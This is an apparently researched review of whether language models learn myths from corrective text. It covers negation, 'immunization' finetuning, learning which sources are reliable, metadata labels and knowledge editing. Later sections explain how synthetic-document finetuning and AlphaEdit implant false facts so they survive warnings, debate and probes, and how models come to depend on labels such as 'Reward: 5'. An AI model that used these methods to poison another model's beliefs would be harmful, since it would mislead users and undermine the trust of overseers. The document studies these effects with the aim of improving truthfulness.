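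They then finetuned a model on plain text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their earlier state and trained it again on the same text. This raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on combined facts from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the result for indirect text.

The advantage was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B answered 27.4% of multi-step questions correctly before this training, 61.3% after training on ordinary statements, and 74.6% after training on the indirect versions.

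These results count against plain true statements as well as debunks, because plain statements produced the negation ratios near 1. Indirect text might avoid the problem, since it can mention Sydney without asserting or denying that it is the capital. But the invented facts had no popular false version to displace, and all the models had already finished pretraining. Zhang, Li and Wu expect facts to be harder to learn efficiently when a model starts from scratch, because it doesn't yet have good representations of language.

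### How models handle "not"

A model can tie a myth to its denial only if it processes the denial differently from an assertion, and models did poorly on early tests of negation. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how often their most likely continuations made the statement false, as "painkiller" would. Larger models in the GPT-Neo family did worse than smaller ones. All of them did much worse when the affirmative sentence came first, because they tended to repeat what they had just read. Corrective text often puts a claim next to its denial in the same way.

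Instruction tuning (finetuning on examples of requests and good responses) helped models reason about negated sentences. Of the models Truong and colleagues tested, only the latest instruction-tuned model did better than chance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a later benchmark of about 400,000 sentences, on which finetuning also improved results but didn't fully solve the problem.

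Recent models still make basic errors with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%. When the models changed their answers, they nearly always named something of the right kind, such as another city.

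A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain may be treating the "not" as a typing error, since people rarely ask such questions. The failure rates on such questions therefore probably exaggerate how badly models understand denials in ordinary prose. The best models do very well when the task is clearly about logic. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) told models which reading of negation to apply, for example whether anything not stated counts as false or as unknown. Two frontier models got every problem in the main test right, while the strongest open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading.

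Yoon and colleagues' findings about the models' internal states are more informative about training on debunks than the failure rates are. In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" shifted the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. The model therefore represents negation itself, and training could use that signal to distinguish denied claims from asserted ones.

But the negated question still goes through the same components that retrieve the ordinary answer. Without a negation, 36.3% of one component's attention went to the words that point to the answer, such as "Spain". With a negation, this fell to 8.6% in cases where the model changed its answer and to 17.2% in similar cases where it didn't. The model weakens its usual answer and promotes a preferred alternative, which fails when the usual answer is too strong. Consistent with this, the model repeated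 its original answer more often when it had been more confident in it. This partial overlap suggests a *k* between zero and one. *k* would presumably be higher early in pretraining, before the model reliably registers "not", than in a fully trained model.

Yoon and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by finetuning the model. Ordinary finetuning on question-and-answer examples raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.8% on one set of questions, but largely because the model learned a few stock replies. Their measure of variety, one minus the share of the most common answer, fell from 90.9% to 8.0%. When the stock reply was the answer the model was supposed to avoid, the finetuned model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before finetuning.

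Their own method compares the model's predictions with and without the negation, exaggerates the difference until another answer becomes the most likely, and trains the model towards the result. The change is larger where the model was more confident in its original answer. This raised the share of changed answers to 96.6%, while variety fell only to 86.5%. A high score after finetuning can therefore come from a general improvement or from a few habits, which matters for judging the strongest evidence in favor of training on denied claims.

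### Immunization

In *model immunization*, developers finetune a model on false claims paired with corrections so that it learns to reject falsehoods, including ones it hasn't seen. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), who propose the method in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, compare it to vaccination because it adds a small dose of clearly labeled falsehoods to truthful data. They argue that misinformation has a recognizable style, such as vague appeals to what "some experts" believe, and that a model can learn to resist that style. They accept that the labels are essential and warn that without them, the falsehoods would poison the model.

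In one study, researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and attached a correction to each. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They finetuned four small open models on this mixture, then tested them on TruthfulQA and on 200 false claims not in the training data.

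| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | False claims rejected before | False claims rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.1% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 55.8% | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 76.0% |

These models became much less likely to accept false claims, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing a claim with its denial simply taught the claim. The improvements are too large to be due to chance on tests of this size. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only half a point on average.

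The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. The untuned models rejected less, 41.5% to 51.0% of the mixed claims, but the comparison is rough because the mix of topics was different.

Raza and colleagues also varied the dose for Mistral 7B.

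| Share of false claims in training | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

They recommend a dose of 5% to 10%, since larger doses add little and cost more general knowledge.

The main weakness is that the first row shows a model with no finetuning. The experiment also needed a model trained only on the truthful SQuAD pairs. Without it, some of the improvement could come from practice at answering questions rather than from the false claims. The steady rise from 2% to 10% suggests that the false claims did contribute, since a benefit from SQuAD alone shouldn't grow as its share shrinks. However, all 1,611 claims were already in use at 5%. To reach 10% or 20%, the training must have repeated claims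 or included fewer truthful pairs, so the higher rows differ in more than the proportion of false claims.

A model can also do better on both tests by favoring denials. The rejection test used only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Namjoo and colleagues found that negations give away many of the true answers in TruthfulQA. To show that the immunized models had become better at telling true from false, the experiment would also have had to test whether they accepted unfamiliar true claims. Raza and colleagues name over-refusal as a risk, giving the example of a model that won't discuss vaccines at all.

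The results also need replication. Three of the four models each improved on the rejection test by exactly 31.5 points, or 63 claims out of 200, which would be a striking coincidence. The results come from a position paper, and Raza and colleagues describe its case as primarily conceptual.

### The missing control in another experiment

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on fraud and false announcements, included the kind of control that the immunization study lacked. The researchers finetuned two models on 249 false notices, such as bogus requests for payment, paired with refusals, and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. They trained a control version of each model for just as long on genuine notices only. They then tested the models on 204 real scams and actionable false claims and 203 legitimate requests, giving them simulated tools for sending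 money or messages.

In the main test, the models first rated how credible each notice was and then decided whether to act on it.

| Model | Untrained | Genuine notices only | False and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: carried out harmful actions | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: carried out legitimate requests | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B: carried out harmful actions | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
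| Gemma 2 9B: carried out legitimate requests | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |

Training on genuine notices alone made the models more willing to act on false ones, so a comparison with the untrained model would have understated the effect of the false examples. The same could be true of immunization, but SQuAD teaches reading comprehension rather than obedience to requests, so training on it could also have the opposite effect. The trained Gemma model also failed to carry out about one legitimate request in six, a problem that a test limited to false items would miss.

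The protection was weaker when the models didn't have to rate the notice first. Llama carried out 70.9% of the harmful actions, compared with 97.9% for its control, but its results varied so much across three training runs that the true difference could be zero. Gemma carried out 43.8%, compared with 98.7% for its control. So the training had partly taught the models to act on doubt that the rating question had raised.

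This experiment measured actions and did not test whether the models believed the notices. A model can act on a notice it distrusts. Before any training or warning, the five models that Kanaan and colleagues tested carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests in notices they had rated untrustworthy. The notices were also about invented organizations, whose deadlines and payment details a model couldn't have learned in pretraining, so training a model to refuse their requests doesn't require it to give up a belief that thousands of documents support.

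### Demonstrating a rejection and adding a document

Immunization and *Beyond Belief* both used demonstrated answers, in which a false statement comes first and the trained response follows. If the training counts the loss only on the response, as finetuning commonly does, the model never has to predict the words of the myth. The two-part formula for "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. This is false" then loses the part that teaches the claim and keeps the part that teaches the denial. Ordinary pretraining on the same two sentences includes both parts.

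Slocum and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on generated conversations in which the assistant treated a false fact as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. The model learned the false fact about as well as it did from ordinary documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it covered only the assistant's. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the user repeating the claim, because in their printed example the user only asks about baking temperatures. Still, the result suggests that a myth in a user's message could do some harm if a developer trains on that message too.

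Demonstrations also teach the model how to respond to a claim, which is narrower than changing what it believes. Immunized models responded better to claims that were not in their training, but Raza and colleagues did not report whether the models became less likely to bring up a myth unprompted, or whether they learned the facts in the corrections. A model could learn to answer "That is false" when a user says that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, and still be as likely as before to make that claim in an essay.

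Immunization also has the usual advantages of finetuning, since corrections come last and make up far more of the text than they would in pretraining. It starts with a model that has already learned what "false" means, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on many debunks before it has learned this.

Developers who write their own debunks may be able to get some of the advantages of a demonstration during pretraining. A training program can show a model certain words without counting the loss on them, as Slocum and colleagues did with a tag at the start of each document. A developer could do the same with the myth in each debunk, so that the model reads "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" but trains only on predicting the denial and the explanation after it. This would stop training from directly making the model more likely to produce the myth, but it would not help with debunks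 already on the web unless software could reliably find the myth in each one.

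## Whether models learn to discount unreliable or labelled text

A developer can choose how a model trains on debunks written for the purpose, but other people wrote most of the myths and corrections in a corpus. Those corrections would go further if the model learned more from a careful medical page than from a careless forum post. Suppose each correction counts for as much as *w* repetitions of the myth. With *a* documents for the myth and *b* for the truth, the truth's share is then

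wb / (a + wb)

which reaches one half when *w* equals a/b. Under frequency matching, which Krestnikov's models roughly followed when one false rule produced all the errors, *w* is 1. If 900 documents name Sydney and 100 name Canberra, *w* would have to be 9.

### An experiment with random tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn a difference in reliability from its training text alone. They finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless alias such as "xyz". Separate documents, called definitions, each linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand.

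In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the rest of the text about the alias, and definitions with a second tag never did. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. Definitions in the table include the word "is", but the model saw only the tag, alias and name in sequence.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Other training text about the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
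| First | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Answers that fit, such as that xyz was a queen |
| First | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Answers that don't fit, such as that abc lived in the UK |
| Second | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. A model that had absorbed the last definition would answer that qwe was a scientist. The model absorbed new definitions more when they had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The difference was small on questions like those in training, but it persisted across 20 runs. It was larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias.

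The model predicted the words of reliable and unreliable definitions about equally well, but it used the unreliable ones less elsewhere. A developer would want a model to treat myths the same way.

The quantity B · D, which measures how far training on one text changes the model's answer in another, may partly explain this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the update from each definition with the updates from matching questions and answers. After the first stage, these updates pointed in more similar directions for definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on those definitions. Learning such a definition therefore also helped with the questions.

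The discount seems to happen during learning, and the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. When the researchers examined its internal activity during a question about an alias, a simple classifier couldn't tell which tag had come with the definition. In psychologists' accounts of memory, by contrast, people have to recall a "negation tag" when they use a claim.

### How far the effect goes

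The model did not fully discount the unreliable definition. In the first stage, it answered new questions about abc slightly worse than questions about aliases with no definition, so it had partly learned the link to Socrates despite the contrary evidence. If models treat forum posts the same way, a myth from an unreliable source still makes their answers somewhat less accurate.

In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, which reversed when they merged the two stages into one. Until someone explains the difference, the experiment is better evidence that models learn to discount a bad source than that they learn to favor a good one.

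The effect also depended on word order. On direct questions about names, it appeared only when the name came after both the tag and the alias. When the name came before the alias, the model performed very poorly whatever the tag, because a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the order was alias, name, tag, the effect disappeared on the direct questions and was weaker on the others. A warning about a source is therefore most useful before the claim, as when a sentence begins "It is a myth that".

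The researchers also tried the words "is" and "is not" in place of the tags, without the first stage. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" ones when asked for a name, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person lived. It may have carried the person's details over to the alias despite the "not", or carried little over in either case. A model that handles a denial correctly when tested on it directly may therefore not do so on questions that depend on it.

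The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text. It weakened as batches became larger and almost vanished when the whole dataset formed a single batch, although the model also learned everything less well in that case. All of these results come from artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave testing on the data that real models train on to future work.

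When the tags were right only 95% of the time, some definitions with the reliable tag contradicted the rest of the text. The model still absorbed these false definitions more than it absorbed accurate ones with the unreliable tag, so the tag's overall reliability had more influence than the evidence about the particular alias. This is the most encouraging result for rare corrections, because it suggests that a source that is usually right might correct a myth even when other text contradicts it. But the contrary evidence in the experiment was only indirect, consisting of answers that didn't fit the name. No document gave a rival name, whereas hundreds of documents state a popular myth.

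Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a similar effect with named sources. They finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. The descriptions were attributed to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the model also saw unsourced text that agreed with one outlet or the other. They then asked the model about the other 20.

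| How often the further text agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave the TechNews answer for new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model took nearly all of its answers from an outlet that was right three times out of four, a much larger share than if it had matched the outlet's frequency of being right. In this test, the model only had to recall a description. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

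### When the majority repeats the myth

In both experiments, a source was "reliable" if it agreed with the other training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as the model inferring a source's reliability from that agreement. The model has no other way to check what is true, so if most documents repeat a myth, a source that repeats it will look reliable.

Li and colleagues showed that such preferences closely follow the majority. In their test with conflicting biographies of invented people, the preference for newspaper style over social-media style was 60.7% for Llama 2 7B, 77.3% for Pythia 6.9B, and 57.2% and 60.1% for two Chinese models tested in Chinese. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with model size. To find its source, they created new preferences and tried to remove existing ones.

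Some biographies began with the name of an invented newspaper. For one group of people, additional biographies in a neutral style supported each newspaper's version. A second group had one biography from each newspaper and no additional support. When both newspapers had equal support in the first group, the model favored neither for the second. As the support became more unequal, the model increasingly favored the better-supported newspaper, even for the second group. It also learned to do this when the only clue was whether a newspaper's issue number was above or below 1,000.

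The model's preference for formal writing was just as easy to overcome. When no additional biographies supported either version, the model favored the one in newspaper style over the one in the style of a novel in 63.9% of statements. This fell to about half when both versions had equal support. When nine additional biographies agreed with the novel version for every one that agreed with the newspaper version, the model favored the novel version.

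This is a problem for corrective text. A model may initially treat a well-written medical page as more reliable, but each popular myth the page contradicts counts as evidence against the reliability of its style or source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could appear consistent enough to mislead a model.

The damage to a source's apparent reliability depends on what else the source contains. Suppose 10 of a medical site's 200 pages contradict popular myths, and the other 190 agree with the rest of the corpus. The site could still look reliable because 95% of its pages match. A site that contradicts a popular belief on every page would look unreliable, however accurate it was. If models weigh sources in this way, corrections should work better scattered among ordinary factual pages than collected in a distinctive format of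 their own. Nobody appears to have tested this with real myths.

As a rough guide to *w*, the 60.7% preference for newspaper style gives odds of only about 1.5 to 1, far short of 9. The preferences for invented outlets were much stronger, but in those experiments every document began with the source's name, and the source's record was easy to learn. All of these experiments used finetuning, and Li and colleagues did not repeat theirs in pretraining because of the cost.

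### True sentences and truthful personas

A model might also use the surrounding text to estimate whether a claim is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can better predict what follows.

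They worked this out with pairs of facts, such as "The capital of France is Paris" followed by "Churchill's nationality is British". In a fraction ρ of the pairs, both facts are correct. In the others, random answers replace both. A model that ignores the first fact can do no better than give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ. If it uses the first fact to tell which kind of pair it is reading, its average loss falls by

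−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

when there are very many possible answers. This saving is 0.50 if 80% of the pairs are correct and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50%. Training therefore rewards the model for keeping track of truth, although the loss never mentions it.

Small models trained on such pairs learned to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. In one setting, a model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, and its internal states began to separate true pairs from false ones after about 7,500. Larger models trained on ordinary text also respond to falsehoods earlier in the text. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Pushing its internal state in the direction that separates true from false statements made the correct answer more likely again.

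It is less certain that falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event was labelled false if the article presented it as not having happened, so an accurate report that a company did not sign a contract and did not pay a fine would count as two false events. This shows that denials cluster, but errors may or may not do the same.

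A bigger problem for correcting myths is that this theory defines the "true" answer as the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. If most documents named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the mechanism would mark Sydney as true and Canberra as false. The errors were also random, so no single wrong answer was common enough to compete with the true one. The theory explains how a language model could discount scattered mistakes, but it predicts that a misconception more common than the correct answer would be marked as true.

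An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), suggests that models group authors who share features into personas, some more truthful than others. An encyclopedic style might mark one persona and a casual style another. A model could then extend a persona's truthfulness to subjects it had never seen that kind of author write about.

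Personas could help a correction if the encyclopedic persona is right about most things and the model generalizes that accuracy to knuckle-cracking. They would also let the casual persona keep repeating the myth, so a user who asks in the style of a forum post might still get the forum's answer, regardless of what the model learned from medical pages.

### Sources and repetition in a prompt

Trained models favor some kinds of source over others when they read conflicting documents in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables with different but equally plausible versions of one detail about an invented person, building or product. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different invented sources. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers,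 and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users.

Repetition alone reversed this order. The researchers paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting version from social media, and presented the social-media version in three ways.

| How the social-media version appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
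| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

With two tables, all the models switched to the social-media version, even when a single user had repeated it. When the two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government's version. So the models responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of users it came from.

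Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference between sources. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with repeated tables as without them, and also instructed it to consider the sources. In one comparison, this combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

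These tests show that even one repetition can override a model's learned preference for institutions. However, the models read both versions, with their sources, in the same prompt, and only the finetuning changed their weights. Repetition may therefore not override sources in pretraining, where the documents are far apart and often don't name their source.

Other tests with prompts also found that models weigh source reliability unevenly. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to ignore dubious sources and resolve contradictions between good and bad ones, and no model did so consistently. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied the reliability stated in the prompt. When the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which a Gemma model followed the wrong answers rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. For a Claude model it rose from 2.6% to 20.3%,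 while GPT-5.4 changed little. Following a source described as 90% reliable can be reasonable, so sensitivity to the description isn't necessarily a fault.

### Pretraining with source labels

If a model has to infer a text's source from its style, developers could help by stating the source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain, such as Wikipedia's, before its text and computed the loss only on the text. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a normally trained one while using 33% less data.

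Their ten benchmarks included TruthfulQA, so this work did measure misconceptions, at least indirectly.

| Model size and training corpus | TruthfulQA, ordinary pretraining | TruthfulQA, with domains |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |

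The 1.6-billion-parameter models improved on all three corpora, by as much as 7.5 points on C4. The other sizes all did slightly worse. The average change over the four sizes trained on DCLM was almost zero. Each result comes from a single training run, and differences of one or two points on 817 questions could easily be chance.

As the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on more of DCLM, its average over the ten benchmarks rose from 48.7 to 55.7, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2. We would expect this if imitating the web better also means repeating more of its errors. The version trained with domains lost much less, finishing at 38.5, but the results at other sizes make it hard to conclude that the domains were responsible.

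It is also unclear whether the model learned which sites to rely on. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, like the tags Krasheninnikov and colleagues used, and the average benchmark score stayed the same. A model can still learn how reliable a site is when only a random string identifies it. But the benefit could also come from learning which documents come from the same site, regardless of their quality. Gao and colleagues leave both explanations open.

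They also put the address of an invented fact-checking site before the TruthfulQA questions. This raised the score of the model trained with domains from 38.5 to 40.1 and the ordinary model's score from 35.2 to 37.1. The ordinary model had apparently learned enough from mentions of such sites in ordinary text to benefit just as much.

Later studies reached different conclusions about which labels help, and none tested misconceptions. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that full web addresses sped up learning but scores for educational quality did not. They could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that more finely graded quality scores did help. Both studies used the same nine benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, commonsense and language but leave out TruthfulQA. *MAPLE*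 (2026) describes models trained on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, but the aim was to answer questions whose answers depend on the place.

JT-Safe-V2's TruthfulQA score doesn't settle the question either, because there is no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the credibility signals. A proper test would train two models on the same pages, label the sources for only one of them, and compare their answers about particular myths.

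### Labels that mark a text as false

A developer could also label the claim itself. Such labels work well in a prompt, but training on labelled text is less dependable. Gracia's models chose the corrected passage of a law 93% of the time when labels in the prompt identified the original and the corrigendum.

Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on generated documents that treated a false claim as true but included clear signs that they were untrustworthy. When asked, the models easily recognized from a disclaimer that the documents were false. Training on them still increased the models' belief in the claim, though less than training on documents without such signs. Labelling a page of myths as false may therefore reduce the harm without removing it.

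One kind of label, an instruction to pretend that the false fact was true, did prevent training from changing the model's answers in its normal role. This worked only in a chat format, so it offers little help with pretraining documents. The result still suggests that a model can learn to produce false text in one setting without relying on it in others, if training separates the settings clearly enough.

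Additional training data can help with that separation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model finetuned on documents about false facts, with each fact stated in a special tag before the document. Training on these documents alone taught the model to follow the tagged facts, but it also started to mention the tag. The researchers therefore added ordinary instructions, answered by the original model, with no tag, an empty tag or an unrelated fact in the tag. These examples kept the model's behaviour unchanged when the prompt supplied no fact. They also included some true facts behind the same tag, because otherwise the model would have learned to treat the tag as a sign that the following text was false. A developer who wants a model to discount myths would want it to learn that association.

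A model may also learn to follow a label regardless of the content it marks. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) finetuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions in one test. Without the note, most answers were still correct, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the dependence. It developed even when the note consisted of nonsense words. If a model came to depend on a label such as "fact-checked", anyone could copy the label onto a page of myths. A developer would have to remove every existing copy of the label from its web data before adding its own.

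## How deeply edited facts replace old ones

A model can give a corrected answer to a direct question and still rely on the old one elsewhere. Research on knowledge editing, which covers any method of changing a trained model's answers about a chosen fact, has examined this problem most closely. Most of these experiments replace a true answer with a false one, the reverse of a correction. But they show how much text it takes to displace something a model learned in pretraining, and how much of the old answer remains.

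### Three ways to edit a fact

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. An editor puts the new fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's first message, and the fact affects the model only while it stays there. Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive prompts for a false fact and used the one that worked best.

Mechanistic editing changes a small set of weights directly, without training documents. Suppose an editor wants a model to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" instead of "Sydney". AlphaEdit, the method that Slocum and colleagues tested, works roughly as follows.

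1. The program looks for the layer of the network where the internal state at the end of the subject, "Australia", does most to determine the answer.
2. It records the state *k* that enters a weight matrix *W* in that layer, and works out the output *v* that would make the model say "Canberra".
3. It calculates a change Δ to the matrix so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v.
4. It allows only changes that leave other facts alone, so that Δk′ ≈ 0 for states k′ collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

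Synthetic document finetuning is the closest of the three to corrective text. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per fact, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a finished chat model on the mixture with the next-token loss. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each fact took 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate.

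### How far the implanted facts reached

The main experiments implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example of an implanted falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
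| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The United States never put its April 2025 tariffs into effect |

The last group provides little evidence about replacing old answers. Before editing, the model had not learned about these events and often treated the false versions as more plausible than the true ones.

Slocum and colleagues tested generality by giving the model tasks that depended on a fact but didn't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, list safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. They tested robustness by challenging the model's answers in several ways.

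| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks that depend on the fact | Mostly used it, except for egregious facts | Mostly failed | Mostly used it, except for egregious facts |
| Inferences and estimates | Used it | Mostly failed | Used it |
| Warning that training had included a falsehood | Belief fell sharply | Failed | Belief fell slightly |
| Debate with a second model over four turns | Often gave the fact up | Failed | Mostly kept it, except for some egregious facts |

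Kansas voters rejected the amendment, with 59% against it. Each model was warned that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The model trained on synthetic documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit went back to the true result.

More reasoning did not help the models recover the truth either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. Its belief in the false facts barely changed, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

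Egregiously false facts replaced the old ones less completely. A model trained on the false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. But the model could still find the mistake in a passage stating the law when researchers asked it to. A model can therefore give the new answer in one kind of task and the old answer in another, and a poorly absorbed correction might produce the same pattern.

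The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that label statements as true or false based on a model's internal states. Standard probes labelled most facts implanted by prompts or documents as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine and implanted truths, caught every egregious and subtle falsehood but missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe also picked up on quirks of the generated text, such as frequent words of surprise.

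These comparisons are somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one short answer with another. The researchers had to break their long descriptions into dozens of single-sentence edits, and the edited models often learned one detail without the rest. Replacing Sydney with Canberra as Australia's capital would suit the method much better. The grading was lenient toward all three methods in one respect, because the judge, another language model, excluded ambiguous answers.

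### What made the documents work

In an appendix to the same study, Slocum and colleagues report training models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per fact. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious facts needed the most. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, answers began to shift after far fewer texts, about 77 per fact. The two studies used different models, facts and tests of belief, so neither number applies generally.

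The variety of the documents affected results on some tests much more than on others. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different writing prompts were used to produce them. At one extreme, models trained only on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks and estimates that depended on the fact.

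The way developers would normally write and test corrections may therefore be inadequate. Training on a few fact-checks of the knuckle-cracking myth, reworded thousands of times, could correct a model's answer on TruthfulQA but have little effect on its advice to a pianist who asks for a routine to protect her joints. A more varied set of documents might include a piano teacher's lesson plan, a rheumatologist's notes and a scene in a novel, all of which treat knuckle-cracking as harmless.

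The documents also needed to agree with each other and state the fact clearly. When the researchers revised a batch of poor documents, making them more consistent and direct helped a great deal, but making them look more realistic helped much less. Documents in recognizable genres worked better than the same amount of plain explanatory text. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible facts, but for one egregious fact, about a supposed programming convention, cutting 40,000 unique documents to 2,000 and repeating them lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

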